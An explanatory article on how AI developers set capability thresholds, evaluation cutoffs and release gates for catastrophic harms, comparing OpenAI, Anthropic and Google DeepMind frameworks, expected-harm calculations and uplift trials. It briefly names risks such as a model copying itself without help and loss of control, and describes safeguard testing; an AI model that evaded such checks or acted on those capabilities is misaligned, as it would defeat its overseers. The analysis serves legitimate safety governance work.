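# How AI developers set safety thresholds and release gates for rare catastrophic harms

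## What thresholds and release gates are

AI developers use safety thresholds to define in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to handle as usual. A release gate is the point at which a developer checks whether its protections match those capabilities, and withholds the model if they do not. Developers apply both to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and set out the rules in published policies called safety frameworks. The rules address harms on the scale of mass casualties or billions of dollars, such as an epidemic started with a model's help or an automated attack on the computers that run a power grid.

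### One model, from training to release

Suppose that a company is about to train a new model, M. It first has to decide how much risk it will accept. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes a risk threshold as an explicit limit on estimated risk, usually with two parts: how likely a harm is and how large. M's developer might accept, say, one chance in 100,000 per year that M helps somebody kill a thousand people. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

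No test can measure such a probability directly. The company therefore decides what M would have to be able to do before the danger became real, and sets that as a capability threshold. One such threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds have become the most common kind in company frameworks because developers can measure capability more easily than risk, even though capability is only an indirect sign of risk. Some schemes also use a cruder measure, the amount of computing power used in training. The Forum recommends it at most as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, since a small model may be dangerous and a very large one harmless.

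Once M finishes training, its testers need an evaluation cutoff, a score the company agreed beforehand to treat as a sign that M may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds". Its biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Suppose the cutoff is 60 correct answers out of 100, and M gets 71.

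That result does not settle the matter, because a model may do well on written questions and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI accepts that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them does not establish that the model has it. A low score can also mislead if the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. To draw out as much as possible, a process called elicitation, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get from the model. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order slower work, such as having human experts try to extract dangerous help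 or running studies in a real laboratory. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

If M has crossed the threshold, the company needs safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm from a capable model. They include training M to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting access to vetted users, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, record how well each safeguard works, and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

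When M reaches the gate in OpenAI's process, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower access. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. A model can face several gates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment to the company's staff, and external deployment. Under the 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical", the level above, needs them during development.

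OpenAI's Astra model has been through much of this chain. In August 2026, the company judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A significant number of Astra's research workloads then stood idle until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed the rating after further tests, making Astra the company's first model at that level. A gate can also allow a limited release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

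### Two errors and who pays for them

A gate can go wrong in two ways. In a wrong release, the company releases a dangerous model because tests missed what it could do or because the safeguards were weaker than they looked. In a needless hold, the company delays or restricts a model that would have done no serious harm.

Most of the harm from a wrong release falls on people who had no part in the decision and may never have used the model, such as the victims of an attack, the hospitals that treat them, and the firms whose systems stop working. The developer also suffers lawsuits and loss of reputation, but it can lose no more than it owns, and the total damage could be many times that.

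A needless hold hurts the developer first. Help Net Security reports that the stricter controls of August 2026 brought "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's frontier research, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that a further pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. These are the company's own statements, and nobody has established that either hold was needless, but they give an idea of the burden a hold places on a developer, whether or not it turns out to have been justified.

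A needless hold also harms outsiders, who go without the model's benefits. GPT-6 Cyber is the clearest case. OpenAI told CNA that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all rated high severity by its maker, Mozilla. OpenAI said they had also used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders need to know about a flaw to repair it, so if OpenAI had locked the model away altogether, some of these flaws would have stayed open for longer, and an attacker might have found them first.

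Holding back a release costs the company money immediately, and the loss shows up in its accounts. Harm from a wrong release is improbable, would come later, and would fall mostly on other people. A company that weighed only its own losses would therefore release too readily. An official who expected blame for a disaster but not for a delay would hold back too many releases.

Moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other. If M's developer lowers it from 60 right answers to 40, the developer will catch more dangerous models but also stop more harmless ones. Only better tests or better safeguards can reduce both errors. In at least some past cases, OpenAI has erred on the side of caution, treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

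### Why rarity matters

Companies that ship ordinary software can reasonably rely on fixing faults after users report them, because the harm from any single fault is usually small. In the trial version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) said that "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step and learning from their use, had improved its safety work.

Catastrophic harm does not fit this pattern, for reasons reflected in OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track. Two of its five criteria are that the harm is "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of 2021, and that it is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel it at once or cannot repair it. In a footnote, OpenAI says that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that "have never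 been realized". Fault reports cannot guide a developer here, because the first one would describe the catastrophe itself.

Suppose that each release of a certain kind has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that makes fifty such releases has about a 95% chance of avoiding one. Its record would then look the same as that of a company whose releases carried no risk, and its staff might reasonably feel that experience had proved them right.

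Aviation regulators set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they can do this because they have data from experience and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack that historical record, may face new kinds of failure, and have to predict both what a model can do and what people will do with it. In 2023, OpenAI called its estimates of risk levels "speculative" and expected research to refine them.

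The same companies rely on trial and error for some harms, and use gates for those where they cannot count on a chance to correct a mistake. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It holds that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release for manipulation of public opinion.

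### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

Definitions of catastrophic harm vary widely. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar figure but referred less precisely to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". Legislators have set much lower thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

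OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher than the legal one. An attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under both state laws but not a severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety measures also address lesser harms. For its legal duties, it keeps a separate definition of more than 50 deaths or one billion dollars in damage from a single incident. That definition doesn't mention serious injuries, which the California statute also counts.

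All these figures give the size of the harm but not its probability. Under SB 53 the risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and OpenAI undertakes to "sufficiently minimize" it. A developer can't determine from either phrase whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is too high.

### Where the frameworks came from, and what they contain

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to pilot one, that September, with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from "low" to "critical". OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high"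 or below. Google DeepMind had also published a framework by the time of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the 2024 edition of *Common Elements*. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The signatories agreed, among other things, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

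Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and METR compared the frameworks element by element. Three of its counts directly concern thresholds and gates, and a fourth concerns the testing they depend on.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
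| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 of 12 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies in the table have all four elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six each lack at least one. Some of the gaps reflect different purposes, since METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks specific to particular uses of AI and do not focus solely on catastrophe. The count also covers only the versions that METR read. Anthropic has since replaced its version, and in August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its own, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

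METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strict it was. Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often check them with private tests that outsiders cannot verify. Their comparison of the rules on cyberattacks supports this. A model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's, and Anthropic, which had earlier left its cyber threshold undecided, dropped the category in February 2026.

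## Deciding how much risk is tolerable and where dangerous capability begins

A developer can set a capability threshold in two ways. It can decide how much harm it would tolerate, estimate the harm that models of different abilities would cause, and set the threshold where the estimate exceeds that limit. Or it can ask experts how a model might contribute to a disaster and set the threshold at the ability that worries them, without estimating the harm.

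In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. They considered risk thresholds more principled, since these directly specify how much risk is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to state a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators had a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

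Most companies define dangerous capabilities without first deciding how much risk is tolerable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. It calls this set a critical capability level. A developer using this method learns what to test for, but not how likely the harm becomes once a model has those abilities.

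OpenAI also has to decide which dangers deserve thresholds at all. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", the two conditions that rule out trial and error. The risk must also be:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
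- **Severe:** the harm could plausibly reach the scale that OpenAI defines as severe.

Three areas meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI keeps others on a separate list for research, including nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help. Because the criteria include measurability, a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for stays off the main list, however serious it may be.

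### The thresholds now in force

Companies revise these documents often. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise its framework, but version 2, from April 2025, appears to still be in force. The latest version Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, from April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

The table below paraphrases the thresholds. Anthropic has two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The CB-1 entry follows the April 2026 wording. The CB-2 entry follows a summary of the May revision, not Anthropic's own text. The summary comes from *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

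| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | High: gives a person with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
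| Biology, upper level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention | CB-2: could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon | None |
| Cyber, lower level | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | None | Uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
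| Cyber, upper level | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None | None |
| AI research, lower level | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fits two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one year | Acceleration level 1: has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
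| AI research, upper level | Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running | None | Automation level 1: fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |

The companies agree most closely on the lower biological level. All three describe a model that helps people without much expertise or money, and Anterola and colleagues think a common standard is more feasible here than elsewhere. They add that the companies agree only on wording. They report that in April 2026 Anthropic conceded it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed CB-1. Anthropic also acknowledged that, on a literal reading of CB-2 as it then stood, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons.

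Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 the following month to match more closely the danger it had in mind, and described the change as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the new one requires a model that could replace the world's leading specialists from start to finish. The new text sounds more demanding, and Anthropic may well be right that it describes the real danger better. But neither version stated a level of risk, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic now accepts more risk than before.

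OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their cyberattack thresholds differently. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes added expected harm, so nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it without estimating that harm. It is in effect a risk threshold without a number. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out a different weakness in OpenAI's wording. The High level depends on automation, but a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could automate their work.

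Two releases in April 2026 showed the practical difference. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 model High for cyber capability, added safeguards and opened a programme of vetted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 on the same test. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, though the company could still choose to restrict the model.

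The thresholds for AI research differ mainly in how much acceleration they require. Anthropic sets its threshold at doubling the pace of overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration unless a model already outperforms human research scientists. Leaving aside the different base years, a model that tripled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one.

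Developers also commit to different responses when a threshold is crossed, so two companies could adopt the same threshold and still offer the public very different protection. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to a fixed minimum of protections at its biological and chemical thresholds, including filters on dangerous requests and controls on access. At its AI research threshold, it commits only to pursuing goals in a published roadmap. Google DeepMind requires an assessment of the residual risk, supported by a safety case, which is a written argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

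### How to calculate expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to put such thresholds on a common scale. For misuse, they estimate the expected harm from each route an attacker might take:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success*

They do the calculation for a world without the AI model and again for a world with it. The difference is the harm the model adds, and they sum it over all the routes.

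Suppose criminals attack hospital computer systems 1,000 times a year. (All the numbers here are invented.) If 0.5% of the attempts succeed and each success does $20 million of damage, there are five successful attacks and $100 million of harm a year. Then a developer releases a new model to the public. Criminals now make 1,500 attempts a year and 1% succeed, so there are 15 successful attacks and $300 million of harm, of which the model has added $200 million.

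If the model had only encouraged more attempts, it would have added 50 million dollars, and if it had only doubled the success rate, 100 million. The remaining 50 million of the increase arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

If the developer considers 50 million dollars of added harm tolerable, it has to cut the added harm to a quarter of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues express this with a multiplier for each release method. Public access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, counts as 1. Access for vetted customers counts as less than 1, and in this example it would have to be 0.25 or less. Publishing the model's weights can count as more than 1, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

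The developer can run the same arithmetic backwards to find a capability threshold. Suppose the number of attempts stayed at 1,000. Total harm could then rise from 100 million dollars to the limit of 150 million, which means seven and a half successful attacks a year, or a success rate of 0.75%. The developer would set its capability threshold at the ability to raise attackers' success rate from 0.5% to 0.75%. If attempts instead rose to 1,500, harm would reach the limit with no increase in the success rate, so any model that made attackers more successful would be too dangerous for public release.

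The success rate is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because most attacks consist of several steps. Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the earlier ones have, then multiply those chances together. If an attacker has a 40% chance of getting into a network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it, then a 50% chance of stealing the data, the whole attack has a 10% chance of success. A model that raised the chance of getting into the network to 80% would double the chance of the whole attack succeeding to 20%.

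Some steps can succeed by more than one method. Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of tricking an employee and an independent 20% chance of exploiting a software flaw. Both methods fail 56% of the time, so the intruder has a 44% chance of getting in.

### Why cyber has figures and biology has none

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to one trillion. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about 68 billion dollars a year. To keep that increase below one billion dollars, a developer would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

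Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative. They chose many of the inputs themselves, including the multipliers for different kinds of release, and fitted the breakdown by attack type to total 500 billion dollars. They also counted only what attackers gain from AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software. They believe defenders already use AI most effectively against these attacks, but they cite no measurement of this. If better defences cancelled that 73%, about 18 billion dollars of added harm would remain.

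Their firmest conclusion is that the added harm from public access to such a model would exceed the limit of one billion dollars. Even if the true cost of cybercrime is at the bottom of the range, the added harm would be almost 14 billion dollars a year. Their estimates of how much AI helps attackers could also be wrong, but they would have to be about 14 times too high at the bottom of the range, or 68 times too high at the central figure, to reverse the conclusion. Whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough is much less certain, because that depends on how well identity checks, monitoring and refusals work, and the necessary measurements may not be public.

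Anterola and colleagues borrow their one-billion-dollar limit from California's SB 53, but it fits awkwardly because the law applies it to a single incident, while their total covers a whole year and consists largely of small crimes. An expected-harm limit treats a hundred thefts of 10 million dollars each as equal to a 1% chance of a 100-billion-dollar disaster. A developer that worries mainly about catastrophe needs to distinguish between the two.

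Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The information a chatbot can supply helps most with planning and parts of enhancement, and existing tests concentrate on these stages. Other stages require equipment, materials and practical skill that written advice may not provide. Researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with preparation and delivery.

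Without those measurements, Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a numerical limit or assign values to the number of attempts or deaths. The physical obstacles alone are not enough reason for comfort. Suppose that better planning raised an attacker's overall chance of success from one in 10,000 to four in 10,000, and that a successful attack killed 100,000 people. The attempt would still almost certainly fail, but the expected number of deaths would rise from 10 to 40. For harms this large, the calculation depends on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

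For AI research, Anterola and colleagues do not use expected harm, because faster research does not lead to any single disaster but could make many other risks worse. They propose measuring the normal trend in AI progress and checking whether a model has pushed progress above it. They report that this test covers the wording all three companies use.

A test that measures how much a model speeds up progress cannot help a developer decide whether to let researchers start using the model, because progress speeds up only after they have put it to work. OpenAI calls its own measure of speed a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with an earlier sign, the arrival of an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has the same drawback, since a model reaches that level only after someone has used the model to accelerate AI development.

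### What aviation and nuclear power can measure

Other industries set numerical limits. Guidance for certifying large aircraft limits the average probability of each failure that could destroy the aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

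According to the guidance itself, the figure of one hundred was a guess. But the rest of the calculation was based on a count of real accidents over a known number of flight hours, and later accidents could show whether the limit was working.

Nuclear regulators have fewer accidents to count. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. It also uses a more practical target, that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A hundred reactors that just met this target would have one such accident per century on average, so an operator cannot use its own safety record to confirm that it meets the target. Engineers instead count the failures of pumps, valves and generators, which happen often enough to measure,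 and calculate how likely they are to combine into an accident.

The expected-harm model for AI has much the same structure as those for aircraft and reactors, but its inputs are harder to estimate. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people try to misuse an AI model or how many of them succeed. Attackers look for ways around safety measures, so a success rate measured this year may not hold next year. Developers also replace their AI models every few months, whereas an aircraft or reactor design may stay in service for decades.

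### Whether AI companies should state a number

A stated risk limit makes companies easier to compare. Google DeepMind promises to reduce residual risk to "an acceptable level", and OpenAI promises to minimise it sufficiently. Both commitments are too vague for a reader to tell which company accepts more risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. The vagueness also has legal consequences. SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, as Anterola and colleagues point out, and a vague framework is easier to obey.

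A number also gives auditors a specific claim to test, unlike a general statement that the developer has made the risk acceptable. If a developer claims that vetted access removes 98.5% of the added harm, auditors can examine how often people with false identities pass its checks, how often users get around the model's refusals, and how well the company protects the weights.

The main objection is false precision. Each input may be little better than a guess, and multiplying guesses does not make them more accurate. In the hospital example, if the model raises the success rate to 2% instead of 1%, the added harm is $500 million instead of $200 million, and the developer has to cut it to a tenth instead of a quarter. Few experts could say confidently which rate was right. A company that wanted to release its model could choose the lower rate in good faith, and the published result would still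 look scientific.

Anterola and colleagues partly accept this objection. Their proposed cyber limit depends on whether a model can complete a simulated network attack from beginning to end, and they say it would stand even if their dollar estimates changed. This seems the right way to treat the estimates for now, because they can show which assumptions matter most and which kinds of release need the closest scrutiny, but for AI they are not yet good enough to use as a release threshold.

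Most companies have not published even a rough figure for how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risk, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the companies lacked a quantitative risk tolerance. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

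These ratings measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behaved. The scores also depend on the criteria, and a reader who thinks numerical limits are premature would give less weight to their absence. A company may also make estimates that it does not publish. In its document on legal duties, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over a model. But the risk tiers it publishes there describe abilities, without probabilities.

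### Choosing the baseline

Any estimate of added harm needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a release looks tolerable. For its biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as the technology improves, so these comparisons measure the absolute risk from AI models. A model can count as dangerous even if competitors already sell something similar.

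A company can instead measure marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists, including other companies' models. Google DeepMind does this once a model has reached a critical capability level, by considering what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if an equally capable model is already available with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework also has a marginal-risk clause.

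A good argument for this approach is that withholding one more model does little to stop criminals who can already get the same help elsewhere, while legitimate users lose its benefits. The argument depends on the models being interchangeable. A second model may be cheaper, easier to use or better at one crucial step, and if the first developer later improves its safeguards, attackers can move to the second.

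Repeated releases create a further problem, because a limit on the harm each release adds does not limit the total. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each adds $40 million of expected harm. If each company applies a $50 million limit to its own addition, all five releases pass. Together they add $200 million, four times what each company considered tolerable. If harm were instead measured from a fixed baseline, set before the first release, the second release would fail the same limit because the total would reach $80 million.

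The fixed baseline is also unfair, because the second company would have to withhold its model while the first kept selling an equally harmful one. A company cannot solve this alone, since it does not control what others release. A regulator could set a risk limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, much as aviation regulators divided the risk they allowed among an aircraft's possible failures.

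## Choosing the test score that triggers action

A capability threshold describes an ability in words, which testers have to turn into a number. For example, a tester cannot tell from OpenAI's lower biological threshold whether the hypothetical model M should have caused alarm at 40 correct answers out of 100 or at 60. Somebody has to choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, measure how well people do on them, and set a score.

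### Proxy tasks and comparison groups

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways of testing. In a relative assessment, testers compare a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe enough. If the new model scores lower on every test, it probably adds no new danger. In a bottleneck assessment, they test whether the model can get people past the step that experts think stops most would-be attackers, such as skilled laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people carry out a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success. A simulation costs far more than a set of written questions, but it does not depend on the experts having picked the right bottleneck.

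A raw score means little until testers know how people do on the same task. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes 33 questions about biological weapons that the company had also given to novices, people with degrees in the field and people with doctorates. Anthropic set the cutoff at matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Opus 4 did so on 17. For a separate set of virology questions with images, the cutoff was the experts' average score, 22.1%.

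Anthropic, like OpenAI, recognises that some tests can only rule a danger out, and most of its own tests do only that. Anthropic set two cutoffs for two long virology tasks, in which the model plans how to obtain a pathogen from start to finish. A score below 50% ruled the danger out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more testing. Over five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

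OpenAI handles doubtful cases in two stages. If a model stays under all the "indicative thresholds" on the automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may decide that no more testing is needed. If the group wants more evidence, it orders "deep dives", which are slower studies with human experts or real laboratories.

Google DeepMind tests models at intervals, so its cutoff also has to allow for progress between tests. The company sets "alert thresholds" meant to go off if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 80 and models usually gain 15 points between assessments. An alert at 75 would come too late, and one at 65 would leave no room for a model that improved more than usual. If progress speeds up, the company can test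 more often or lower the alert threshold.

### Weighing the two errors

To choose a cutoff score, a developer needs to know how likely a new model is to be dangerous, how often each possible cutoff would misclassify a model, and how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 new models are dangerous and 80 are safe, and that releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The low cutoff catches 95% of the dangerous models and flags 40% of the safe ones, while the high cutoff catches 70% and flags 10%.

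| Per 100 models | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 1 | 6 |
| Safe models held | 32 | 8 |
| Total cost, in needless holds | 100 + 32 = 132 | 600 + 8 = 608 |
| Expected cost per model | 1.32 | 6.08 |

In general terms:

*expected cost = chance of danger × share of dangerous models missed × cost of a wrong release + chance of safety × share of safe models flagged × cost of a needless hold*

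The low cutoff prevents five wrong releases but causes 24 extra needless holds. The high cutoff is therefore better only if a wrong release is less than 4.8 (24 ÷ 5) times as bad as a needless hold. That ratio looks far too low for harms on the scale of mass casualties, but a developer that counted only its own losses might reach a similar one.

The prior chance that a model is dangerous matters as much as the losses from each kind of error. If only 1% of new models were dangerous, the expected loss per model would be about 0.45 with the low cutoff and 0.40 with the high one, so the high cutoff would be better even at 100 to 1. Two people who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about the cutoff if one of them thinks dangerous models are rarer than the other does.

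If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as holding a safe one, passing the low cutoff in this example does not justify release. One of the 49 models that pass is dangerous, so releasing all 49 would cause a loss of 100, while holding them all would cause a loss of 48. The developer should therefore hold every model or find a better test. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch more than 97.6% of dangerous models before a pass justified release.

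Developers lack most of these numbers. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, they would need a set of models known to be dangerous, and nobody has one. The calculation is still worth doing because developers have to state their assumptions to do it. It also suggests why OpenAI's two stages are sensible. The automated tests can have a low cutoff because a false alarm there leads to a deep dive, not necessarily a delayed release.

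### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

Anthropic came unusually close to deriving a cutoff from an estimate of risk. For Opus 4, it ran an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance on a harmful task. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

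Anthropic concluded from its analysis of the threat that an uplift of five times or more (or a raw uplift of 0.8) would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. The group without Claude scored 25% on average. The group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant made at least one critical error.

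Opus 4's uplift was thus below the lower cutoff, and so acceptable. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to the cutoff to rule out the danger, and the spread in the scores supports that caution. Each of the two averages used to calculate the uplift had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true averages had been 20% and 65%, well within those margins, the uplift would have been 3.25 times.

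Anthropic's upper cutoff, an uplift of five times, was apparently impossible to reach. Its reported multiples appear to be simple ratios of average scores, and the unaided group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores from every participant with Claude would have made the uplift only four times. Because a multiple depends heavily on how well people do unaided, developers who use one need to check that the score that triggers action is attainable.

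Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill learned only in the lab. It adopted a similar cutoff anyway, to be conservative. Few other developers had run a comparable trial. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that grades AI companies on safety, listed one at Anthropic and none at the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

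### Acting when a developer cannot rule out danger

The other results for Opus 4 were mixed. It did well on the virology tasks, fell far short on the weapons questions, and could not design DNA fragments that would both assemble properly and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Deloitte's experts, who spent three days trying to extract dangerous help, reported substantially higher risk in some parts of the process and serious errors in others.

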